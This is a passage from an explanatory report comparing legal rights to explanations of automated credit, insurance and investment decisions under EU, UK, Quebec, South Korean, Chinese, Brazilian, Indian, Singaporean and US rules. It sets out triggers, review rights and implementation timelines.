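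The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive describes all of this as a right to "human intervention", which suggests that an automated reply would not be enough.

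The wording does not limit the right to people whom the lender refused. A customer who received a credit card with a disappointing limit, like some of the Apple Card complainants, could ask how the bank assessed her. She would not have that right under the American rules on adverse action.

When a lender rejects an application, a European customer gets less information than a US customer. The European lender must tell her of the rejection without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her so, and inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. A US notice gives or offers the principal reasons for the rejection, but Article 18 does not require the European notice to state them, and the notice only points her to a procedure for obtaining an explanation.

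Lenders may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. An employee reviewing the software's decision therefore can't overrule it out of sympathy for the applicant, and must find something in the assessment that was wrong or missing. A good explanation is important for the review as well, because it tells the applicant which facts to correct or add.

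An explanation may also reveal a breach of the directive's rules on data. A lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It must not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, or take information from social networks, and it must not rely only on credit history. An applicant would therefore have grounds for complaint if the explanation mentioned her social media posts.

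Article 13 of the directive adds a smaller duty. Lenders and credit intermediaries must tell consumers clearly when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their data. The article doesn't require them to explain how the offer was personalised.

### Decisions based on a high-risk system

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops or markets a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys scoring software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is normally both. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems cover areas such as documentation and human oversight. Article 86 is unusual because it gives a right to the person affected by a decision.

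*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording of the right to an explanation. The right arises when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused applicant might cite her right not to suffer discrimination. If these conditions are met, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

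The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies even when a human takes the final decision. CK used the GDPR to find out how a system had turned her data into a score, whereas an applicant who uses Article 86 can ask what the bank did with the score, including whether an employee considered anything else. Article 86 does not give the applicant a right to a review.

Credit scoring is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. The entry covers only natural persons, so it does not apply to models that score companies. It also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A separate entry covers life and health insurance.

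The Act allows a provider to classify a listed system as not high-risk if it meets certain conditions. According to Osborne Clarke, a market surveillance authority can re-examine that classification, and the provider faces fines if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft. A lender could also argue that a basic scorecard is not an AI system. Neither the exception nor this argument affects the other two rights, which apply to any kind of automated processing.

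### How the three rights fit together

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply together, and a customer can rely on both. *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025) treats data protection as now part of consumer credit law, but concludes that the directive still needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. For ordinary consumer loans, the directive already entitles the customer to an explanation of the logic and its effect on the decision, so Article 86 adds little. The phrase "to the extent" leaves some room for argument. A customer whom a loan officer refused partly because of a doubtful payslip might argue that the directive covers the creditworthiness assessment, while Article 86 also covers the other main elements of the decision. The bank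 could answer that checking the payslip was part of the assessment.

Article 86 matters more for people the directive doesn't cover. The directive protects consumers, so it doesn't help a sole trader who wants a business loan, and mortgages come under a separate directive. The table below compares some typical cases.

| Case | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, once it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
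| Bank's software refuses a consumer loan by itself | Yes, from the bank | Yes, from the bank | Little or nothing to add |
| Bank employee refuses a consumer loan because of a bureau's low score | Yes, from the bureau | Yes, from the bank | Little or nothing to add |
| Bank employee weighs a score with other evidence and refuses a consumer loan | No | Yes, from the bank | Perhaps the other elements of the decision |
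| Bank employee does the same for a sole trader's business loan | No | No | Yes, from the bank |
| Phone operator refuses a contract because of a bureau's low score | Yes, from the bureau | No, because it is not a credit agreement | Little or nothing to add |

In the second row, the customer can demand an explanation from two firms, but perhaps only one of them has the information to give it. The directive obliges the bank to explain the logic of the automated processing. The CJEU observed in SCHUFA that a lender generally has no access to that information when a bureau calculates the score. Banks will therefore need contracts that oblige bureaus to supply explanations. Without such a contract, a bank can explain how it used the score but not why the score was low.

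The AI Act may have a similar gap. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under its own authority, and a bank that only receives a score from a bureau may not be using the bureau's system in this sense. In the fourth row, the sole trader's right would then depend on whether the bank ran the software itself. If it didn't, she could argue by analogy with SCHUFA that the bureau was the deployer and had taken a decision by scoring her. But she would struggle, because the score was not decisive in her case.

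### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's rules for high-risk credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with those for the other uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote of 16 June for the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, the official reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems were not ready.

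It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86. The amended timetable delays three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and none of the eleven changes the guide lists concerns it. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

But the right applies only where there is a "high-risk AI system", and the provision that makes a credit-scoring system high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. Article 86 may therefore have no system to apply to until December 2027. The amending law also moved the cut-off in the Act's transitional rule to the new date, so the later date seems the better reading. That rule exempts high-risk systems already in use before the cut-off, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and it could keep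 an unchanged scoring model outside Article 86 well beyond 2027.

The amending law is part of the "digital omnibus", a package with which the European Commission wants to simplify EU rules on technology. A separate proposal in the package would amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted Article 22 to make clear that a firm that meets the conditions may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would have made the contract exception easier for online lenders to use, since a bank can almost always find an employee to look at an application.

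National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped the proposed change to Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations that opposed the change, reported that it no longer appeared in the Council's draft compromise. Negotiations continued on a revised text dated 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the Omnibus as on its way to Parliament and predicted that the Council would deliver less reform than the Commission had sought. Parliament could still revive the change, but unless both institutions adopt it, Article 22 and the duties that the CJEU derived from it will stay as they are.

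The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, but its effect varies by country. Member states must pass their own laws to implement a directive, and a customer normally needs such a law to enforce the directive's terms against a private lender. States had until 20 November 2025 to adopt these laws, and most missed the deadline. The Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 of the 27 states as having received formal notice from the Commission for failing to report full transposition into national law.

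By 1 October 2026 the number had fallen to 16. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) lists them as Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission gave them two months to comply, after which it can take them to the CJEU and ask for financial penalties. Some may have passed part of the necessary legislation, and others may have finished since.

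Austria was on the first list but not the second. Its Consumer Credit Act 2026 took effect on 20 November, as Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the country's retail association, confirms. In Spain, the directive's new guarantees for borrowers were still not in force in early October, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026). If a bank combined a score with an employee's judgement, an Austrian customer can now demand an explanation and a review, while a Spanish customer may have to wait for parliament to act. The Spanish customer could still use the GDPR if she can show that the score alone determined the credit decision.

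## What must lenders explain to customers in other countries?

Outside the United States and the EU, lenders' duties to explain decisions mostly resemble those in one of the two. The United Kingdom, Quebec, South Korea, China and Brazil have data protection rights similar to the GDPR's, and most of these rights apply only when software makes the decision alone. India's central bank requires banks to give reasons for refusing a loan however they reached the decision, much as US law does. Singapore asks financial firms to give explanations but does not require them to.

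### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A UK lender no longer needs a contract, a statute or the applicant's explicit consent before it lets software decide alone, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, described this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

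The safeguards apply when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and was made without meaningful human involvement. The lender must then give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not define "information about decisions", so a lender could have taken this to mean it could send every applicant the same paragraph.

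The ICO rejected that reading in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (March 2026). It says the law requires lenders to explain the actual outcome and not just repeat the general description in a privacy notice. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO says the law also requires a concise rationale for the decision about that particular person. Beyond these legal requirements, it expects a well-run lender to say which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result.

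The applicant doesn't have to ask for this information. Under the ICO's draft *What rights do people have?* (2026), a firm must give people information when it collects their data, when they ask for a copy of it, and when it makes the automated decision. In the draft's example, an online retailer that offers credit tells customers at sign-up that it will analyse their past behaviour and transactions and run a soft credit check. As they go on shopping, it sends short notices explaining how it will use particular purchases to set their credit terms.

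If the applicant challenges the decision, the lender has one month to act, or three if the request is complex. The human reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and should look at the data the system used and any new evidence. Spot checks don't meet the requirement, because the applicant has to be able to start the review. The ICO also advises lenders to track the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

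A lender can avoid all of this by meaningfully involving a person in the decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists the automatic refusal of online credit as a significant decision. It would count an employee's involvement as meaningful only if she reviews the case before the decision takes effect, understands the system and can overrule it. Under the Act, anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A credit score is a form of profiling, so a review by an employee who sees little besides the score will probably not count as meaningful.

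The draft may leave a gap, because it does not count the mechanical application of a rule that a human set in advance as a decision by the system. Its example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A lender that automatically rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy might claim to be doing the same. The comparison is strained, because a bankruptcy is part of the applicant's own financial history, but the draft does not settle the matter. A US lender would have to name the bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal.

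None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *Technology* page schedules the final version for winter 2026, and the regulator's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called it forthcoming on 13 November. By then the Information Commission had replaced the ICO, a change that DCMS, the responsible ministry, announced on 30 September in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance will also feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Ministers can make regulations that add to the safeguards or define meaningful human involvement.

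### British refusals in which a human took part

Under section 157 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 (*Part X Ancillary Credit Businesses*), a lender that turns down a consumer because of information from a credit bureau must tell her so and give her the bureau's name, address and telephone number, whether or not the decision was automated. Failure to do so is an offence, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *Credit reference agencies*.

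The section doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant what in her file counted against her. CPAG adds that the bureaus can't tell people why a lender refused them. She can get her file and look for mistakes, but if it is accurate, she may still not know why she was refused. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling would help her if the bureau's score had been decisive, but it came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

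The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers, also enforces a set of rules called the Consumer Duty. Since July 2023, the Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes communicating in a way they can understand. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) cites the Duty as one way the FCA applies the principle that AI should be transparent and explainable.

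The Duty applies whether or not software made the decision, but it does not list what a refusal letter must say. A lender that sends an unintelligible letter may well breach it. It is harder to say whether a clear letter that gives no reasons is also a breach, and this probably depends on what the customer needed to know to act. Customers cannot sue over a breach of the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms.

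On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices from its supervision and testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the Duty and the treatment of vulnerable customers as one of its three main subjects. The FCA has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI. LawFuel reports that firms welcomed this but struggled to work out how the existing rules apply to new uses. The examples should help firms apply those rules, but they don't give refused applicants any new right.

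### Quebec: a notice first, then reasons on request

Section 12.1 of Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993) requires firms to explain automated decisions in two steps. A firm that uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing must tell the person so by the time it tells her the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision", and that she has a right to have the information corrected. The section took effect in September 2023, two years after the amending law received assent, as Lavery's *Amended Private Sector Act* sets out.

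The section applies to decisions regardless of their significance, so a borrower whom the software approves can also ask for the principal factors, for example if she is unhappy with her credit limit. Another provision requires firms to keep the information behind a decision for at least a year, so she does not have to ask immediately.

"Parameters" is an awkward word here. The legislature more likely meant something like criteria than a neural network's numerical parameters, since a list of numbers would not help customers correct their files or argue their cases.

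The firm must also let the person submit observations to an employee who is "in a position to review the decision". The section does not oblige the employee to reconsider the decision or reply. The duty to provide the opportunity is still enforceable, because Quebec's privacy regulator can impose penalties on firms that breach section 12.1 of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

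The section clearly covers lenders that operate under provincial law, such as Quebec's financial cooperatives. Canada's big banks are federally regulated, and it is debatable how far provincial privacy law applies to them. The federal privacy statute of 2000 contains no equivalent right. Bill C-27 would have created one that covered a system's predictions and recommendations as well as its decisions. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

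### South Korea: three laws on one loan

South Korea has a right to explanation specifically for credit. Since August 2020, Article 36-2 of its Credit Information Use and Protection Act has let people ask credit bureaus and lenders whether they used automated evaluation to score them or to decide on a loan and its terms. If so, people can ask for the result, the main criteria, and an outline of the information used.

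She can then submit information that she thinks will improve the result. If the information used was wrong or out of date, she can ask the firm to correct or delete it and to recalculate. The article does not require a human to do the recalculating, so the firm could meet the request by running the same model on the corrected data. That is enough when the problem was a wrongly recorded debt, but it is of little use to someone who thinks the model itself treats her unfairly. The firm may refuse these requests on certain grounds, such as when complying would make it difficult to enter into or maintain the financial relationship.

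Because the article covers credit scoring as well as lending decisions, a credit bureau must explain its own score even if a bank employee made the final decision. In the EU, under the SCHUFA ruling, a bureau must do this only if its score plays a determining role in the decision.

Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's general privacy law, adds a similar right and has been in force since March 2024. It covers decisions by fully automated systems, expressly including AI. People can ask for an explanation, which the implementing decree requires to be concise and meaningful and to include the types of personal data used and how they influenced the decision. People can also refuse a decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, and the firm must then either not apply it or have a human process the case again.

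The right to refuse does not apply to decisions based on consent, a specific law, or the needs of a contract. Most loan applications involve a contract the applicant has asked for, so a borrower may be able to get an explanation but not insist that a person redo the decision. Specific rules in the credit act also take priority over the general privacy act where both apply.

The AI Basic Act, the most recent of the three laws, has been in force since 22 January 2026 and classes loan screening as "high-impact" AI. Firms that provide such AI, or offer products and services that use it, must tell users in advance. They must also prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results and main criteria, as far as technically feasible. Under a general principle in the Act, people whom AI significantly affects should also be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation.

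The credit act is still the more useful law for a refused borrower, because it specifies whom she can ask and what she can ask for. The AI Basic Act sets out no comparable procedure for individual requests. A bank that buys a scoring system and uses it only internally may also argue that it is merely a user of AI, and the Act places few duties on users. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

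### China and Brazil: short provisions with different gaps

Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can require a firm to explain a decision made through automated decision-making if it has a major influence on their rights and interests. They can also refuse to have such a decision made solely by automated means. A refused loan would very likely count, though the article gives no examples.

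The word "solely" appears only in the right to refuse, so the right to an explanation seems to cover decisions in which an employee played some part, provided that automated decision-making produced the decision. But the law defines automated decision-making as a program that analyses a person's behaviour or circumstances, including credit status, and then decides, so a bank could argue that its software only advised the employee.

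The article does not specify what the explanation must contain, so a lender could name one factor, describe its model in general terms, or do both. It is also unclear what happens when someone uses her right to refuse after the software has turned her down. The natural reading is that a person must then decide, but the article sets no procedure or deadline. If the lender rejects her request for an explanation, it must give reasons for the rejection, and she can sue.

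The same article forbids unreasonable differences between individuals in prices and other terms of trade. A borrower who suspects an algorithm set her interest rate unfairly can therefore complain about the rate itself as well as a missing explanation.

In Brazil, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, expressly including those that define a credit profile. If asked, the firm must also provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy.

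If the firm invokes secrecy, the data protection authority may, but need not, audit the system for discrimination. An audit helps protect the public from a biased model, but it does not give the applicant her explanation. In the EU, by contrast, an authority or court would decide how much of the explanation she may see.

A Brazilian lender can answer a request for review by running the application through software again, because the law does not require a human reviewer. The version passed in 2018 required one, but the government removed the requirement before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress voted to restore it in a weaker form, and the president vetoed it. His stated reasons were mostly about lending. He said human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable, interfere with credit risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit to consumers.

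Brazilian borrowers also have rights under the law on credit histories, known as the *cadastro positivo*, which entitles them to know the main elements and criteria of the risk analysis, again subject to business secrecy. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, held that credit bureaus may score consumers without their consent, but that consumers can ask what personal information was used and where it came from. This lets a borrower spot a wrong entry, but not find out how much it affected her score.

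### India: reasons for every refusal

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, requires banks to tell applicants in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan application. The rule does not mention software. It originally covered only small loans, but in 2007 the central bank extended it to loans of any size and to credit cards. Its 2022 directions on cards call for the specific reasons for a rejection.

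An Indian applicant must therefore be given reasons without having to ask, whether a model, a loan officer or both turned her down. In this respect the duty is wider than the British, Canadian and Korean ones and close to Regulation B, though the US rule is much more detailed. The Indian code refers to the main reasons "in the opinion of the bank", and has nothing like the American commentary on which factors a lender must select or how precisely it must name them. An Indian bank that wrote only "low credit score" would have a better chance of defending its letter than an American one.

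Banks must also have a complaints procedure in which someone at least one level above the original decision-maker hears disputes over lending decisions. The central bank wrote this rule for decisions by staff, and it does not fit a model perfectly because a model has no rank in the bank's hierarchy. Still, a bank could hardly comply by having the same software review the complaint.

India's banking rule matters more to borrowers than its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Act does require firms to ensure that personal data is complete and accurate if they are likely to use it for a decision that affects the person.

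### Singapore's voluntary principles

In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published 14 principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). They cover technologies that "assist or replace" human decision-making, so they apply even when an employee is involved in the decision.

Under the principles, a financial firm should tell customers in its general communications that it uses AI and data analytics. If a customer asks, the firm should clearly explain what data it used to make a decision about her, how the data affected the decision, and what consequences the decision may have. She should also be able to appeal or ask for a review, and the reviewer should consider any relevant, verified data she supplies.

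As written, this is a better explanation than a customer can demand in China or Brazil, because it connects her data to the outcome, but she cannot enforce it. Singapore's data protection act lets her see her personal data and find out how a firm has used it, but gives her no specific right concerning automated decisions. If a bank refuses to explain, she depends on its goodwill or on the supervisor's influence.

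The Authority also warned that too much transparency could confuse customers or help people manipulate the models. Under a voluntary standard, each firm decides how much transparency is too much, and a firm that prefers to disclose little has an incentive to set the limit low.

### What triggers the duty, and who has to ask

The table compares the main duties. It leaves out the AI Basic Act and the Consumer Duty, which do not give customers a defined procedure for requesting reasons.

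| Law or standard | Trigger | What the customer learns | Automatic or on request | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; in the draft guidance, its rationale | Automatic | By a human, on request |
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | Notice of automation automatic, the rest on request | Observations to an employee able to review |
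| South Korea, credit act | Automated scoring or lending decision | Result, main criteria, outline of data used | On request | Recalculation, not necessarily by a human |
| South Korea, privacy act | Fully automated decision | Result, types of data, main criteria and procedure | On request | Human reprocessing, with broad exceptions |
| China, Article 24 | Automated decision-making with a major influence | An explanation, with no set content | On request | Right to refuse a solely automated decision |
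| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | Criteria and procedures, subject to secrecy | On request | Yes, but a human need not do it |
| India, lending code | Any rejected loan application to a bank | Main reasons | Automatic | Complaint heard at a higher level |
| Singapore, FEAT (voluntary) | Decision that AI or data analytics drives | Data used and its effect on the decision | General disclosure automatic, the rest on request | Yes, on request |

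The trigger makes the largest difference when a person decides with the help of a model. Suppose an employee weighs an applicant's credit score against her payslips and refuses the loan. In India she gets the main reasons. In the UK she gets the name of the credit bureau, if its information led to the refusal. In Quebec, section 12.1 gives her no right to an explanation, although her score may have mattered as much as in a fully automated refusal. In South Korea she can't demand the explanation required for automated decisions, but she can ask the bureau to explain her score and ask the lender what information from the bureau led to the refusal.

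As under the GDPR, a lender can try to avoid rules that apply only to fully automated decisions by having an employee sign off each refusal, and the applicant can't tell whether the employee did more than that. The UK addresses this problem by testing whether human involvement was meaningful. South Korea's credit act defines automated evaluation as one in which no employee takes part, so on a literal reading, even minor involvement by an employee would be enough to avoid the rules.

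Explanations on request cost lenders less, since most customers never ask. But a customer has to know that a decision was automated before she can ask about it. Quebec deals with this by making the lender disclose the automation along with the decision. Neither Article 24 in China nor Article 20 in Brazil requires a lender to mention software when it announces a refusal, so a customer may have a right to an explanation without knowing it.

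### How many countries have binding rules?

The most direct count of AI rules comes from CGAP, a partnership of development organisations housed at the World Bank, which searched more than a hundred jurisdictions. CGAP's *Key Regulatory Developments for AI in Finance* reports that 31 jurisdictions, including China, the EU, Peru and South Korea, had enacted binding AI rules that apply across sectors. Another 17 had proposed a bill or were considering whether they needed one. Non-binding rules were far more common. 85 jurisdictions had introduced some, including those with binding rules. The post is undated, but its count of national AI strategies runs to February 2025, so the other figures probably also describe early 2025.

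Crisanto and colleagues cite a separate Stanford University count, in which 32 of 128 countries had passed at least one AI-related bill between 2016 and 2023. The similar totals are partly coincidental, because a bill can mention AI without imposing duties on every sector. CGAP's total also depends on whether it counted the EU as one jurisdiction or as 27 countries, which is unclear from the post.

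Neither count measures how many countries give borrowers a right to an explanation. CGAP places Brazil among the countries that had only a bill, yet Brazilians have been able to request the criteria behind an automated credit decision since their data protection law took effect in 2020. Indian lenders' duty to give reasons predates most AI legislation and would not appear in a search for AI rules. Conversely, a binding AI law may regulate training data or require firms to register their algorithms without giving refused borrowers any right to an explanation.

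CGAP also found that at least 50 jurisdictions had issued AI guidelines specifically for financial firms, most of them non-binding. Qatar's binding rules require financial firms to get approval before launching an AI tool and to tell customers how decisions that involve AI may affect them. This warning gives customers less information than the reasons an Indian bank must give for refusing a loan.

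## How do the duties differ for insurance, investment advice and fraud checks?

The explanation duties in data protection law cover automated insurance quotes as well as automated loan refusals. Most other explanation duties come from the rules for particular products and vary widely, even within one country. An investment adviser in the EU must explain each recommendation to a retail client in writing, while a car insurer there may have to explain its price only if the customer asks. A bank may commit a crime if it tells a customer that it suspects her of money laundering.

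### Insurance premiums and claims

A lender mainly decides whether to lend, whereas an insurer accepts most applicants and decides what to charge them and, perhaps years later, whether to pay a claim. A duty to explain only rejected applications would therefore miss most of the decisions that matter to policyholders.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets standards for the sector and has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors to require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where an outcome could materially affect consumers or the insurer's solvency. The paper applies existing standards, such as the rule that insurers must handle claims in a "timely, fair and transparent manner", and adds no new ones.

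The IAIS wants explanations to suit the people who receive them. A policyholder who asks might get a plain account of the main factors behind her premium, such as her age and driving history. Auditors and supervisors need to know how the insurer collected its data, how important each input is and why it made its technical choices. If software only processes invoices for the finance department, people outside the firm are unlikely to need an explanation.

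The paper's three sample explanations for customers show how hard the task is. In the first, a driver who sees her premium broken down by percentage learns which factor mattered most, but not whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium. In the second, a claimant learns that the "timing and nature" of the incident matched patterns that call for further checks, which is too vague for him to answer. In the third, a chatbot states that it is 85% confident in its answer about a policy and offers to connect the customer with a person. That may be a useful warning, but it doesn't explain how the chatbot arrived at the answer.

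An insurer can avoid some of these problems by using only simple models, or by using complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. If it relies on a complex model, it can apply post hoc methods, provided it documents their limitations. The IAIS accepts that even this may not be enough for systems that combine images, audio and text. It suggests human oversight or other safeguards for these, and says insurers "could instead consider" simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak. The CFPB's withdrawn circular was stricter, as it said a lender couldn't use a model if it couldn't give accurate reasons.

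### The EU's line between health and car insurance

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The category does not include car, home or travel insurance. Once the high-risk rules apply, customers can use Article 86 to ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. Someone refused health cover would therefore have a much stronger case for an explanation than someone charged a slightly higher premium.

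The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, published an *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) that addresses the uses the Act leaves out. The opinion advises insurers to tell customers who ask, in simple and non-technical language, how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them. Insurers that base a decision on AI should also tell brokers, because brokers have their own duties to customers.

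A customer would struggle to enforce this. EIOPA addressed the opinion to supervisors and says that it sets no new requirements. The opinion interprets existing laws, mainly the Insurance Distribution Directive, which obliges firms to give customers objective and comprehensible information about the insurance *product*. That duty does not easily extend to explaining how an algorithm set one person's price. A driver refused by an insurer's software without human involvement would have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

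EIOPA also allows insurers to compensate for a missing explanation with other measures. For example, when software estimates repair costs from photographs of a damaged car, nobody may be able to say exactly why it estimated €800 for a dent, but the insurer can have an assessor check the figure. The check makes the estimate more reliable but doesn't give the claimant a reason for it.

EIOPA left high-risk systems out of its opinion to avoid overlap with the AI Act, but the Act's high-risk rules have since been postponed to December 2027. Until then, insurance law still applies to life and health insurers, but they have neither the Act's detailed rules nor, on a literal reading, EIOPA's guidance. Car insurers already have that guidance, even though the EU considered their decisions less dangerous.

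### American insurance rules

ECOA covers credit, while US states do most of the regulation of insurance. But the federal FCRA applies to insurers that use credit reports. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a first quote can be an adverse action if it is higher than it would have been without the report. The customer then gets an FCRA notice, but the notice doesn't have to break down the premium.

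In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the US state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and roughly half the states had issued it by late 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers remain bound by existing law when they make decisions with AI, and should have a written programme for controlling its use. The programme should include procedures for telling affected consumers that AI is in use and giving them an appropriate level of information. Insurers largely decide what level is appropriate, and the bulletin gives consumers no individual right to reasons.

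New York is more demanding. Its Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter in July 2024 on the use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. An insurer that refuses someone, limits their cover or charges them more should detail all the information behind the decision, including its specific source. It can't use a vendor's trade secrets to justify a vague answer. If a life insurer relied on a purchased score derived from shopping records, it should tell the applicant about the records and who supplied them. This goes well beyond Regulation B, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a decision.

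Colorado passed a law in 2021 that forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that draw on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Insurers' main duty to explain under this law is to tell the state's insurance commissioner how they use the data and models. The rules implementing it began with life insurance in 2023 and expanded to private car and health insurance in October 2025. They also require a process for handling consumers' questions that gives people the information they need to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. This test is unusual because it depends on what the consumer can do with the answer.

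### Investment advice and trading

EU law requires more explanation of investment advice than of almost any other financial decision, and did so before AI became an issue. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, an adviser must find out about a client's knowledge, finances, objectives and risk tolerance. Before a retail client acts on the advice, the firm must normally give her a suitability report, which sets out the advice and how it meets her objectives and circumstances. She gets the report without having to ask for it, whether a person or software produced the advice.

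The report explains why the recommendation suits the client, which can differ from how a model arrived at it. Suppose an automated adviser recommends a short-term bond fund to a cautious client who needs her money in three years. A good report would explain how the fund fits her three-year horizon and the loss she can afford. A feature-attribution method might instead attribute 40% of the model's choice to her age. That figure could be accurate and still not help her judge whether the fund is right for her.

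A firm could write a convincing suitability report for a product that its model chose because it earned the firm a higher fee. The client could not tell this from the report. Other parts of MiFID II have to address the problem, such as the duty to act in the client's best interests and the rules on conflicts of interest.

In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) warned of opaque decision-making and overreliance on AI. It said firms should be transparent with clients about the role AI plays, and that management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Under ESMA's earlier suitability guidelines, automated advisers should tell clients how far humans are involved and how to reach one. Investment advice is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 86 adds no further right.

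In the United States, brokers must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Neither rule generally requires a written explanation of each recommendation. In 2017 guidance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal investment regulator, advised automated advisers to describe how their algorithms manage accounts and what the algorithms' assumptions and limitations are. An American client may therefore get an explanation of how the algorithm works overall (a global explanation), while a European client gets an explanation of the specific recommendation (a local explanation).

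The SEC proposed a stricter rule in July 2023. Firms that used predictive analytics in their dealings with investors would have had to look for conflicts of interest in the technology and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The rule would have forced firms to understand what their models were optimising, which would have addressed the weakness of the suitability report, though it would not have required them to explain anything to customers. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

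Trading algorithms mostly concern supervisors, because the software often does not decide an individual customer's application. Under MiFID II, national authorities can require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies, limits and controls.

### Why fraud checks get different treatment

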